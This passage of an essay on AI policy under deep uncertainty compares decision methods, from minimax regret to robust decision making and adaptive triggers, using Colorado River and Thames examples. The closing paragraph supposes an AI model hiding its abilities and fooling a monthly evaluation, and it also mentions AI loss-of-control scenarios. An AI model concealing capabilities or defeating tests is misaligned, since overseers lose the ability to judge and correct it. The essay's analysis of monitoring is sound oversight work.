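The low temperatures are also partly due to the simple model, which lets people remove more carbon from the air than they emit. In the economists' plotted example, this begins in the twenty-second century. The planner also commits to a whole path at the start and never revises it. The objection from irrelevant alternatives is weaker here, though, because the economists measure regret against the cheapest of all feasible paths. Adding another feasible path to the candidates therefore cannot change the regret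 of the others.

This work's treatment of values may be its most useful part for AI policy. Because discount rates are partly moral judgments, the 42 combinations vary in their moral views as well as their factual assumptions. DeCanio and colleagues argue that people with incompatible values might all accept a policy that limits how far it falls short by anyone's standards.

The earlier invented trade-off between risk and delay shows how that could work. In that example, the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent at full speed, 8 per cent with a one-year slowdown and 7 per cent with a three-year slowdown. Suppose one minister thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 40 years of AI's benefits, while another thinks it would be as bad as losing 300 years. The table shows the years lost to delay plus the expected years lost to catastrophe.

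| | Total loss if a catastrophe counts as 40 years | Total loss if it counts as 300 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4.0 years | 30 years | 6.0 years |
| One-year slowdown | 4.2 years | 25 years | 1.0 year |
| Three-year slowdown | 5.8 years | 24 years | 1.8 years |

One minister prefers full speed and the other prefers a three-year slowdown. Minimax regret selects the one-year slowdown, which is neither minister's first choice, but each loses at most one year by their own reckoning. The second minister could still object that the method gives a year of regret the same weight for both ministers, which is another value judgment. Gan also uses minimax regret to compare policies for an AI company.

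### Info-gap robustness

The rules so far start from a list of futures. Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a single best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a policy stopped being good enough. The robustness of a policy is

the largest α such that the policy meets the standard for every value within α of the estimate.

The best policy is the one with the greatest robustness.

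Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent at full speed and that each year of safety research during a slowdown removes an estimated 30 per cent of the remaining risk. The government wants to keep the probability at or below 9 per cent. A one-year slowdown should reduce the probability to 7 per cent. The policy would still meet the standard if research removed only 10 per cent of the risk, so its robustness is 20 percentage points. A two-year slowdown would meet the standard if research removed only about 5 per cent a year, so its robustness is about 25 points.

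If the government tightens its standard to 7 per cent, the robustness of the one-year slowdown falls to zero, because any overestimate of the research would make the slowdown miss the standard. An account of info-gap that Sniedovich (2022) quotes in a review stresses this trade-off between the quality of an outcome and its protection from error. The trade-off is a warning to anyone who plans around a model's central result. The account also discusses "innovation dilemmas", in which one option looks better but is more uncertain. Full speed and the pause could easily be such a pair.

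Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, rejects the claim that info-gap is radically different from earlier theories, because its robustness calculation is a form of maximin. In his version, the decision-maker picks a policy and an amount of error α, and the policy is tested against the most harmful value within that error. The score is α if the policy still meets the standard and zero if it doesn't. Choosing the policy and α with the best guaranteed score gives exactly the info-gap answer. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that this calculation was already known as the "radius of stability".

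Sniedovich reports Ben-Haim's view that info-gap cannot be maximin because its horizon of uncertainty, α, can grow without limit, so there is no worst case. The proof that info-gap is maximin answers this objection by having the decision-maker choose α, since there is a worst case for any given α. The proof seems correct, but it would matter mainly to someone who had adopted info-gap as an alternative to worst-case thinking.

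His complaint about the estimate is more damaging. When uncertainty is severe, the best estimate is probably poor, and info-gap analysis covers only the area around it. In the example, the one-year slowdown has a robustness of 20 points whether the true effect of research lies between 0 and 40 per cent or could be anything, including an increase in risk. A policy that fails only in a small area near the estimate ranks below one that works near the estimate and fails everywhere else.

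The most robust choice can also change with the estimate. Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides her money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If she estimates their returns at 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three-fifths of her money in the first asset. If she estimates both at 20, it is to divide the money equally, and the calculated robustness almost doubles. Unless she has a good reason to prefer one pair of estimates, she has no good reason to prefer either way of dividing her money.

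Info-gap works well for an engineer who has measured the strength of a beam and wants a margin for error. Sniedovich accepts that data and experience can justify relying on an estimate, but says that the uncertainty is then no longer severe. Most estimates in AI policy lack that support. Gan's figure for the value of safety research comes from a guess about regulation, so being 20 points away from it means very little.

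### The probabilities behind a choice

Bayesians hold that a consistent decision-maker should express uncertainty as probabilities and maximise expected value. Their main objection to the other rules is that a decision-maker who refuses to state probabilities still relies on them implicitly. This is also an argument for predict-then-act.

In the original table of three policies, the halt has the highest expected score only if the probability of C is above one in three. A minister who picks the halt because of maximin is therefore acting as if she believed C was that likely. If she actually thinks the probability is 5 per cent, maximin has led her to a policy that looks poor given her own beliefs.

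Maximin also makes little use of evidence. If ten years of research showed that C is almost certainly false, maximin would still select the halt as long as C stayed on the list. If the minister crosses C off, she in effect gives it a probability of zero. Minimax regret has the same problem, since a future with a probability of one in a million can determine the largest regret. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include is a rough judgment of probability.

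Defenders can answer that a choice of policy reveals only part of what someone believes about the probabilities. If B and C are equally likely, the halt is best when A's probability is below 14 per cent, the pause is best between 14 and 65 per cent, and full speed is best above 65 per cent. Two ministers who put A's probability at 20 and 60 per cent would both choose the pause, so they would not need to agree on a number first.

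They can also point out that an invented probability does harm when people trust it. A government that accepts the optimist's weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent chooses full speed over the pause for an expected gain of 6.5 points. If equal weights would have been more accurate, that choice has an expected loss of 13 points. A Bayesian would say that a government with doubts about the optimist should move its weights closer to equal. This is sensible for one person, but a cabinet whose members trust different advisers would have to agree on how far to move them, and the uncertainty is deep because of disagreements like this.

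The Bayesian objection refutes the claim that these rules avoid judgments about likelihood altogether, but it doesn't show that a government should act on precise probabilities when it has no good way to choose them.

### Ord's warning about regret

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related criticism in a July 2026 interview. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact".

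Ord was discussing how people who want to make AI safer decide what to work on. Someone might avoid a five-year project, such as writing a book or building an organisation, because she would feel foolish if AI transformed the world just before she finished. Ord puts the chance of such a transformation within five years at about 20 per cent. If the long project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a short one, its expected value is still eight times as high. If the chance of wasting the work were 50 per cent, it would be five times as high.

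Ord criticizes a feeling, whereas minimax regret is a calculation that can recommend the opposite of what the feeling suggests. Suppose the short project achieves 1 unit whenever AI arrives, while the long one achieves 10 units if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The long project's maximum regret is 1 unit, when AI arrives early, and the short project's is 9, when AI arrives late. Minimax regret therefore recommends the long project, as Ord does.

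His warning applies to the formal rule when the probabilities are lopsided and fairly well known. If AI had a 95 per cent chance of arriving early, the long project would have only half the expected value of the short one, but minimax regret would still favour the long project. The rule makes most sense when nobody can give a credible figure. Ord does give one, but his 80 per cent range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

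The philosopher Dana Howard argues in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* that it can be both rational and authentic for patients to consider future regret when making medical decisions that could change their lives. But a patient has to live with her own regret, whereas when a minister delays AI, most of the people who gain or lose had no part in the decision. The minister's fear of looking foolish is a poor guide to their interests.

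Ord thinks people who are uncertain about AI timelines should prepare for both early and late dates rather than plan for whichever they like. He compares AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The nearby town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon and earthworks in case it erupts late. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* extends this to the whole portfolio of work on AI. Different people can prepare for different dates, which can reduce everyone's regret without requiring each person to hedge. A government deciding on a slowdown has less room to diversify, because it cannot run the same companies at full speed and half speed at once.

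### Ranges of probabilities

Imprecise probabilities are a compromise between giving an exact figure and giving none. A minister might say that A has a probability of between 20 and 50 per cent, C has between 10 and 30 per cent, and B accounts for the rest. The analyst then calculates each policy's expected score for every combination of probabilities in those ranges, and drops any policy that some other policy beats in every combination.

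With the three original policies, the pause scores highest throughout the minister's ranges, so she can choose it without narrowing them further. At the point most favourable to full speed, where A is at 50 per cent and C at 30, the pause scores 61 and full speed 57. At the point most favourable to the halt, where A is at 20 per cent and C at 30, the pause scores 56.5 and the halt 49.

Suppose an adviser then persuades her that the probability of A could be as high as 80 per cent. Full speed now has the highest expected score in part of the range, but the pause still always beats the halt, so she needs another rule to choose between full speed and the pause. She could compare their lowest expected scores, which favours the pause by 56.5 to 33. Or she could apply regret to the expected scores, which also favours the pause, because it would fall at most 11 points short of the best policy, while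 full speed could fall 32.5 points short.

Comparing policies by their lowest expected scores is the same as maximising expected value if each probability range shrinks to a single number. If each future could have any probability from 0 to 100 per cent, a policy's lowest expected score is its worst score in the table, and the halt wins as it does under maximin. Between these extremes, evidence can affect the choice, because learning more about C narrows its probability range without ruling it out.

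Critics can fairly say that wide ranges often fail to settle the choice, while narrow ones bring back the false precision that the method was supposed to avoid. The endpoints are also judgments. A minister who says that A is at most 50 per cent likely will struggle to explain why it could not be 51, but she can test how much the exact limit matters. With her other limits unchanged, full speed stays ruled out until the upper limit for A passes 56 per cent, and the halt stays ruled out until the upper limit for C passes 46 per cent.

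## Searching many simulated futures for a policy's failures

A realistic model has far too many possible futures to compare policies by hand. Thirty uncertain inputs, each limited to a high and a low value, give more than a billion combinations. In robust decision making, analysts test a policy in a sample of perhaps a few thousand futures, then use a computer to find what the futures with bad results have in common.

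The approach grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In April 1982 a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands, and everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to use the two months of the voyage to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody would trust.

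*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) separates two uses of a model. The first is to combine what people know about a system into one program, which can stand in for the real system once it has passed its tests. The second is exploratory modelling, in which no run counts as a forecast. It is meant for cases where no model can pass such tests, which for now include AI catastrophe.

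### One policy, a thousand futures

Robust decision making begins with a policy that someone already wants, not with probabilities, and proceeds in a cycle:

1. The parties to the decision choose a policy to test, list the uncertainties and say which results would count as failure.
2. An analyst samples futures and runs the policy in each.
3. The analyst marks the failures and searches for conditions that they share.
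4. The parties consider how likely those conditions would have to be to change their choice.
5. They revise the policy and start again.

Suppose a government plans to double the time that AI takes to reach some high level of capability. The policy fails in any future where this makes a catastrophe more likely than it would be at full speed. Three things are uncertain, and all the ranges here are invented:

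- H, the cumulative hazard at full speed, lies between 0.05 and 1.39, which means a probability of catastrophe between 5 and 75 per cent
- s, the share of H that is state hazard, lies between 0 and 100 per cent
- c, the share of all hazard that the extra safety research removes, also lies between 0 and 100 per cent

Doubling the time doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard as it was. The cumulative hazard under the slowdown is therefore

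H × (1 + s) × (1 − c)

and the policy fails if this is greater than H. Anyone can solve this example by hand, but the same procedure works for models that nobody can solve.

The analyst then picks 1,000 futures with a Latin hypercube sample. The computer cuts the range of each input into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. Each input therefore takes 1,000 different values, spread evenly over its range, however many inputs there are. A regular grid of 1,000 points with three inputs would give only ten different values of each, and purely random draws would leave gaps and clusters.

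Historical data can rule out some futures, but often fewer than modellers would like. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, RAND researchers used a model with thirty uncertain inputs and kept only settings that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. A computer search for the most varied set of futures that passed this test found 1,611. Their mid-twenty-first-century greenhouse gas emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten, but the study's combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust across them. AI modellers have far less historical data for ruling out futures.

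### Describing the failures

In the slowdown example, a typical sample of 1,000 runs contains about 300 failures. A minister can do little with a list of 300 bad futures. Scenario discovery is the search for a short description of these failures in terms of the model's inputs.

The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The algorithm starts with a box around all 1,000 runs, 30 per cent of which are failures. It then tries cutting a slice, say 5 per cent of the runs, from the top or bottom of each input's range, and makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures. Here the first cut removes the 50 runs in which research works best, none of which is a failure, so the proportion rises to 300 out of 950, or 31.6 per cent. The algorithm repeats this many times. It is "patient" because each cut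 is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

Suppose the cuts eventually leave a box in which state hazard makes up more than 40 per cent of the danger and research removes less than 47 per cent of it. The box contains 280 runs, and 240 of those are failures. Analysts judge it by two scores:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 240 / 300 = 80 per cent

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box = 240 / 280 = 86 per cent

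A description with low coverage misses many of the futures in which the policy fails, while one with low density includes many in which the policy works. Enlarging the box usually raises coverage but lowers density, so the analyst has to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

| State hazard's share | Research removes | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Below 50% | 450 | 295 | 98% | 66% |
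| Above 40% | Below 47% | 280 | 240 | 80% | 86% |
| Above 60% | Below 37% | 148 | 148 | 49% | 100% |

None of the boxes restricts H, the total amount of danger, because H multiplies both sides of the comparison and so doesn't affect whether the slowdown backfires. Two advisers who put the risk of catastrophe at 5 and 75 per cent could therefore agree completely about when a slowdown would make things worse, though they would still disagree about whether it was worth the delay. Their time would be better spent finding out how much danger comes from running existing models and how much danger can be removed by research.

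The boxes have straight sides, but the true boundary between success and failure in this model is curved, so no box can have both perfect coverage and perfect density. Analysts sometimes use decision trees instead, which can describe several separate regions. When a model has dozens of inputs, chance patterns in the sample can also lead the algorithm to restrict an input that has no real effect. A simple way to check for this is to test the box on a fresh set of runs.

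### Revising the policy

Based on the box, a government could also restrict how much companies use their most dangerous models during the slowdown, to limit the extra state hazard. If state hazard is proportional to use, the same 1,000 futures give these results.

| Cut in use of dangerous models | Futures in which the slowdown backfires |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 40% | 9% |
| 50% | None |

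Halving use for twice as long leaves exposure unchanged, so any research done in that time is a gain. But the revised policy also needs testing, because it can fail in new ways. Companies would lose income, and safety researchers might learn less from models that few people use. The analyst adds these effects to the simulation and repeats the cycle. A revised policy may also delay some measures until warning signs appear.

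It is easy to try every setting of a single lever, but a real policy might also vary the length of the slowdown, the size of training run it covers and the compute that companies must devote to safety. Many-objective search looks for good combinations without first merging the outcome measures into one score. It usually uses an evolutionary algorithm, which creates a few hundred policies at random, runs each through a set of futures and records its result on every measure. The algorithm drops a policy if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. For example, a policy that cut use by 45 per cent and still backfired in 12 per cent of futures would lose to the 40 per cent cut in the table. The algorithm then combines and slightly alters the surviving policies to make new ones, and repeats the process until the set stops improving.

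The survivors form a trade-off curve when there are two measures, such as backfiring and lost use, but with four or five they form a surface that no ordinary chart can show. Users then need software that lets them set a limit on one measure and see how much the others worsen. University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* combines a search of this kind with robustness tests and interactive charts to study the river.

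A powerful search is also good at exploiting a model's mistakes. For example, if a model of AI policy leaves out rivals, the search will tend to favour long slowdowns, because losing the lead does no harm in the model.

### Planning for a drier Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and Mexico depends on it too. In 2010 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps them manage the river, began studying whether the river could meet demand over the next fifty years. RAND tested robust decision making in a pilot project, and the agency then adopted it for the study itself.

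*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how analysts created 23,508 futures by combining almost 2,000 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. Some of the sequences came from historical and prehistoric climate records and others from climate models. The agency's planning model then simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060.

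The two most important tests were whether the flow from the upper states to the lower ones averaged at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and whether the surface of Lake Mead, behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet. Existing management failed these tests in many futures. Scenario discovery found that failures for the lower states required both a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions, so officials could not dismiss them as the product of a speculative climate model.

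Participants then put together four packages of measures. One concentrated on reliable supply and another on the environment. The third included every measure in either of those, and the fourth only the measures in both. The simulations added measures from each package when reservoirs or river flows fell too low. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective. Other measures, such as ocean desalination, could help in futures that needed more investment.

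The Bureau of Reclamation used the same family of methods again to plan for the end of 2026, when the current operating rules expire. It argues that relying on one set of assumed risks can make a plan needlessly expensive or austere if the future turns out better than expected. McNeece (2026), in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*, puts the number of modelled futures at 1,200. In critically dry futures, even "large and unprecedented reductions" in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs, according to the agency's draft environmental statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026). A method that only ranked the options would not have made this clear.

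There is much less evidence that the method leads to better decisions. An alliance of ten large American water utilities recommends this type of planning, and the Bureau of Reclamation has used it in two major studies, so practitioners evidently find it useful. But its popularity is weak evidence that it improves decisions, and RAND's own specialists say its effects still need a more thorough evaluation. The method is mainly meant to help people who disagree about the future agree on what to do. Yet Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the seven states had still not agreed how to share the cuts. That may not be the method's fault, since knowing when a reservoir will run low does not settle who should give up water.

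To test robust decision making fairly, researchers could give some groups of officials a best-estimate forecast and others a description of where each policy fails, then compare the policies they choose. Researchers could also apply the method to data from before 1990 and see how its recommendations would have worked out since. Without such tests, the strongest argument for the method is that it uncovers problems that people recognise as real once they see them.

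### Proposals and a pilot for AI

*Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), posted on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed doing the same for AI. It followed *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the methods. The proposal is to build an agent-based model, a simulation in which actors each follow their own rules. The actors would include AI developers, regulators, the public and perhaps AI systems themselves. Uncertainties would include the speed of progress and the number of secret laboratories, and policy levers would include licences, audits and tracking chip sales. Researchers would search for the policies that work best in the futures where things go badly, then test those policies in tens of thousands of other futures.

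The proposal rejects DICE as a foundation because it assumes perfect foresight and markets in balance, which are poor assumptions for a period of very fast change. That is reasonable, but an agent-based model needs rules for how regulators and companies react, and somebody would have to guess those too. When a reader asked what such a model would show, the author replied that it was hard to say before anyone had built one.

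Another proposal, from 2026, was for a consultancy or a free software model to serve think tanks that work on AI. It uses a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to show how quickly possibilities multiply. China might blockade the island or invade it. The factories might survive, be blown up to prevent their capture, or stand idle because the staff stay at home. The American government might or might not have stockpiled chips. Its author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance, and warned that if think tanks all adapted the same model, they could all make the same mistakes.

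The first attempt to put some of these ideas into practice came that August, when Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no distinctions. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The three distinctions give eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. They sought variety rather than likelihood, to avoid the narrowness of the American government's list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

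They then listed 65 government capabilities, such as cutting off a deployed AI system, and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. For each capability and scenario, raters judged whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, Mengesha and colleagues ranked the capabilities under five rules. One counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without severe side effects. Others counted only those in which it had no substitute, or in which it would change the course of the crisis. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. They suggest that, if a full study confirmed this, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

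However, the rules agree partly because four of the five count capabilities that are only moderately effective, and coordination is at least moderately useful in almost any crisis. The fifth rule requires a decisive effect, so a government that wants to stop a crisis, and not just manage it better, would get different advice. Mobilising institutions meets this rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems meets it in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability.

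Another result may be more useful if it holds up. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with only half of them might have almost no protection. The gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise was also largest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36 per cent. But the team rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two people rating each one, and they consider the rankings tentative. They also say that expert time is the main obstacle to completing the other four-fifths of the table.

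Like robust decision making, the pilot uses a deliberately varied set of futures and compares decision rules, but it relies on human ratings rather than equations or simulations. It also concerns preparation for a crisis, so it cannot show whether a one-year slowdown would make a crisis less likely. Gan's model of an AI company comes closer to a computational study. As of October 2026, no published study appears to take an AI policy through the whole cycle of sampling thousands of futures, describing the policy's failures and revising it.

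Most of the parts needed for such a search already exist. An analyst could take the parameter ranges that Epoch AI suggests for GATE, add a hazard equation like Gan's, and sample parameter values for both. Getting governments and companies to agree on what counts as failure would probably be harder than running the combined model.

### Probabilities hidden in the ranges

Robust decision making is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but an analyst who samples evenly from a range has arguably assigned some. In the slowdown example, research could remove anything from 0 to 100 per cent of the hazard. If a more pessimistic analyst caps the range at 50 per cent, without any new evidence about AI, the share of futures in which the slowdown backfires rises from 31 to 61 per cent.

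The same dispute has come up over the Colorado River. Some experts told Aspen Journalism that the flow estimates in the 2026 draft do not allow for the water shortages that climate change will bring. If they are right, any policy that looks robust across those flows has been tested against futures that are too mild. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own scenarios. They write that when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios determines the weighting, but that adding explicit weights would bring back the need for predictions. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, also ask whether the preference for robust policies owes its appeal to unstated probabilities.

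Defenders can reply that the useful result is the description of where failures occur, and that the share of failures was never meant as a forecast. The description holds up well in the example. Under the pessimistic analyst's range, the box with more than 40 per cent state hazard and less than 47 per cent removed by research still has coverage of about 80 per cent and density of 86 per cent. All the failures occur where research removes less than 50 per cent, so cutting off the upper half of the range removes only successes.

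The difficulty returns when people use the box to choose a policy. On average, the slowdown raises cumulative hazard by 30 per cent inside the box and, with the original ranges, lowers it by 47 per cent outside. It therefore reduces hazard on average unless the probability that the future falls inside the box is above about 60 per cent. Two ministers who put that probability at 10 and 50 per cent could both support the slowdown. But under the pessimistic range, the slowdown lowers hazard outside the box by only 10 per cent and the break-even probability falls to about 25 per cent, so the minister who put the probability at 50 per cent should oppose it.

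The objection therefore applies to any result that averages over futures. An analyst can reduce the problem by repeating the calculation with different ranges and reporting whether the choice changes, as it does here for one minister but not the other.

### When the model is wrong

Influenza topped the British government's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues point out that planners did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without having symptoms, such as Covid-19. The planners could have simulated thousands of influenza pandemics, with every combination of severity and speed, and still have missed the possibility of symptomless spread.

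The slowdown model has a similar gap because it leaves out rivals. If slowing down also lets a careless competitor take the lead, adding a fifth of the original hazard, the slowdown backfires in 45 per cent of futures instead of 31 per cent. The box that covered 80 per cent of the failures now covers only about 62 per cent, because the slowdown can do harm even when there is no state hazard. Running the original model more times would not have corrected this error, only made the estimate of 31 per cent more precise.

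The usual answer is to treat the equations as uncertain too. Half the runs could include the rival and half leave it out, and scenario discovery could then identify the rival as one of the conditions for failure. This works for known disputes, such as whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips, but not for effects that nobody has suggested. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that public decisions about using AI often face this difficulty, because officials have not identified all the consequences or options, or even settled what the problem includes.

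Even a flawed model can produce a useful counterexample. If a run shows a slowdown backfiring because companies keep using dangerous AI systems for longer, officials can check how companies would use those systems without trusting the rest of the equations. A run where the policy succeeds is harder to check this way, because its success may depend on something the modeller forgot to include.

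## Policies that change when warning signs appear

A government that knows where its policy fails can start with a modest policy and prepare others to use if conditions get worse, so it doesn't need a single policy that works in every future. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a method for planning such a sequence and tries it out on Dutch water management.

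### Planning a sequence of policies

Every policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is its sell-by date, which differs from one future to another. A dike that can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise will last 100 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, but only 50 years if it rises by 10. A rough date is enough, such as "probably in about 50 years, and at the earliest in 40".

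The planner then works out which policies could take over at each tipping point and draws the routes like a metro map. In one example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four others could replace it. Two of them would meet the targets for the rest of the century in every scenario, and a third would meet them for only about five years. The fourth would meet them for the rest of the century in all but one scenario, so it may be a good choice if it is cheap and the planner can still switch later.

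An early choice can also remove later ones, which planners call lock-in. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, supplies much of the country with fresh water in dry periods. As the sea rises, engineers could install huge pumps to move the lake's excess water into the sea. They could instead build higher dikes and let the lake rise, so that water still drains out by gravity and the lake stores more for droughts. If they chose the pumps and kept the lake at its present level, they would lose that extra storage. Haasnoot and colleagues did not expect anyone to need the higher lake before 2080, but suggested planning rules that would keep it possible.

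They also compared the routes that three kinds of people would prefer: those who trust government control, those who put the environment first and those who favour markets. The routes diverge later in the century, but all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

The sell-by dates in the Dutch case came from expert judgment and earlier studies. The current policy seemed likely to last about 30 years, until newer modelling raised the estimate to about 50. Planners can adjust an adaptive plan for such an error if they keep checking. They therefore choose signposts, which are indicators to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which a prepared action starts. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because most actions take time to produce results.

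### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier protects London from North Sea storm surges, and rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* includes a diagram of how to time the decision on what comes next. The planner plots an indicator such as sea level over time, marks the value at which London needs a new defence, and counts back the years needed to plan and build it. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision must come sooner.

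The German development agency GIZ (2024) gives a lead time of 20 to 30 years for a major change to the Thames defences. A replacement or upgrade has to be working by 2070, so the government must make its decision sometime between 2040 and 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline from 2050, the date in the original plan, to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the upgrades downstream of the barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Monitoring the sea would not have revealed the error in the earlier estimate, because the error was about how quickly planners could act.

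In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. It later found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the review also reopened the choice among them.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the Thames plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. That is frequent enough for a decision decades away. It is too early to know whether the plan will protect London, and Haasnoot and colleagues cite an older warning that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. The Thames planners have an advantage over AI policymakers because engineers can calculate how much water a barrier will hold back, while nobody knows the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous.

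### What an open choice is worth

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of committing now. It arises when a choice is hard to reverse and people would learn something by waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government must decide whether to allow the release of a powerful AI system, and that nobody can undo the release. There is a 70 per cent chance that the system is safe, in which case releasing it now would bring 100 points of benefit, and a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would do 150 points of harm. Releasing it now is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 points on average. If the government waits a year, it learns for certain whether the system is dangerous, but the benefit of a safe system falls to 90 points. It then releases the system only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 ×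 90 = 63 points on average. The option to wait is worth 63 − 25 = 38 points.

If the government learned nothing during the year and released the system anyway, the average would be 18 points, which is worse than releasing now. Waiting does as well on average as releasing now if research has about a 16 per cent chance of exposing a dangerous system, assuming that researchers never mistake a safe system for a dangerous one. The case for delay therefore depends on what researchers would do with the time and on whether the government would act on bad news.

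Opponents of a slowdown can appeal to option value too, because losing the lead to a rival may also be irreversible.

### Where the trigger has to be

In the following invented example, a safeguard takes 12 months to build and must be ready when AI can handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles at a steady rate, work has to start at

trigger = 40 hours × 2^(−12 / doubling time in months)

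If task length doubles every four months, it doubles three times while the safeguard is being built, so the trigger must be set at 40 / 8 = 5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 12 hours. The table shows what happens if the government plans for one pace and gets the other.

| Trigger | Task length doubles every 4 months | Task length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
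| 5 hours | Safeguard ready on time | Safeguard ready 9 months early |
| 12 hours | Safeguard ready 5 months late | Safeguard ready on time |

In the late case, AI would already be handling tasks of about 96 hours when the safeguard was ready.

The government can reduce this risk by shortening the lead time. If it designs the safeguard in advance and needs only six months to build it, the two triggers become 14 and 22 hours. If the government then plans for the slow pace but AI advances at the fast one, the safeguard will be about two and a half months late instead of five. Infrequent testing lengthens the lead time. If the government tests only every three months, AI might pass the trigger just after a test, so the lead time is effectively 15 months. At the fast pace, the trigger would then have to be about 3 hours.

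The trigger must also state the success rate at which a model counts as able to "handle" a task. On METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed five hours at a 50 per cent success rate, while the longest horizon at 80 per cent was still about three hours in May 2026. A government that had written "five hours" into law without a success rate could have spent months arguing about whether the trigger had been met, and could also have faced disputes about how reliable such measurements are for long tasks.

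Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between assessments. They think investment in innovation should continue without waiting for a trigger, whatever people believe about timelines, while help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs.

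### False alarms and late signals

In the table, the low trigger wastes money by introducing the safeguard nine months too early if progress is slow, and the high trigger leaves people unprotected for five months if progress is fast. If both paces are equally likely, the low, 5-hour trigger is better when a month without the safeguard does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a month of having it too early. This condition is easy to meet for a cheap monitoring system and much harder to meet for a halt to all development. That is a reason to attach cheap, reversible actions to early signals and to require stronger evidence for drastic ones.

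Random error complicates these policies. Suppose a company tests its model every month for signs that the model is hiding its abilities, and the test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. Acting only after two alarms in a row cuts this to under 3 per cent. But if the test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, the company will need an average of 2.8 monthly tests before it acts, up from 1.25. These figures assume that the results are independent. A model that can fool the test once may be able to fool it every month, in which case repeating the test will not help.

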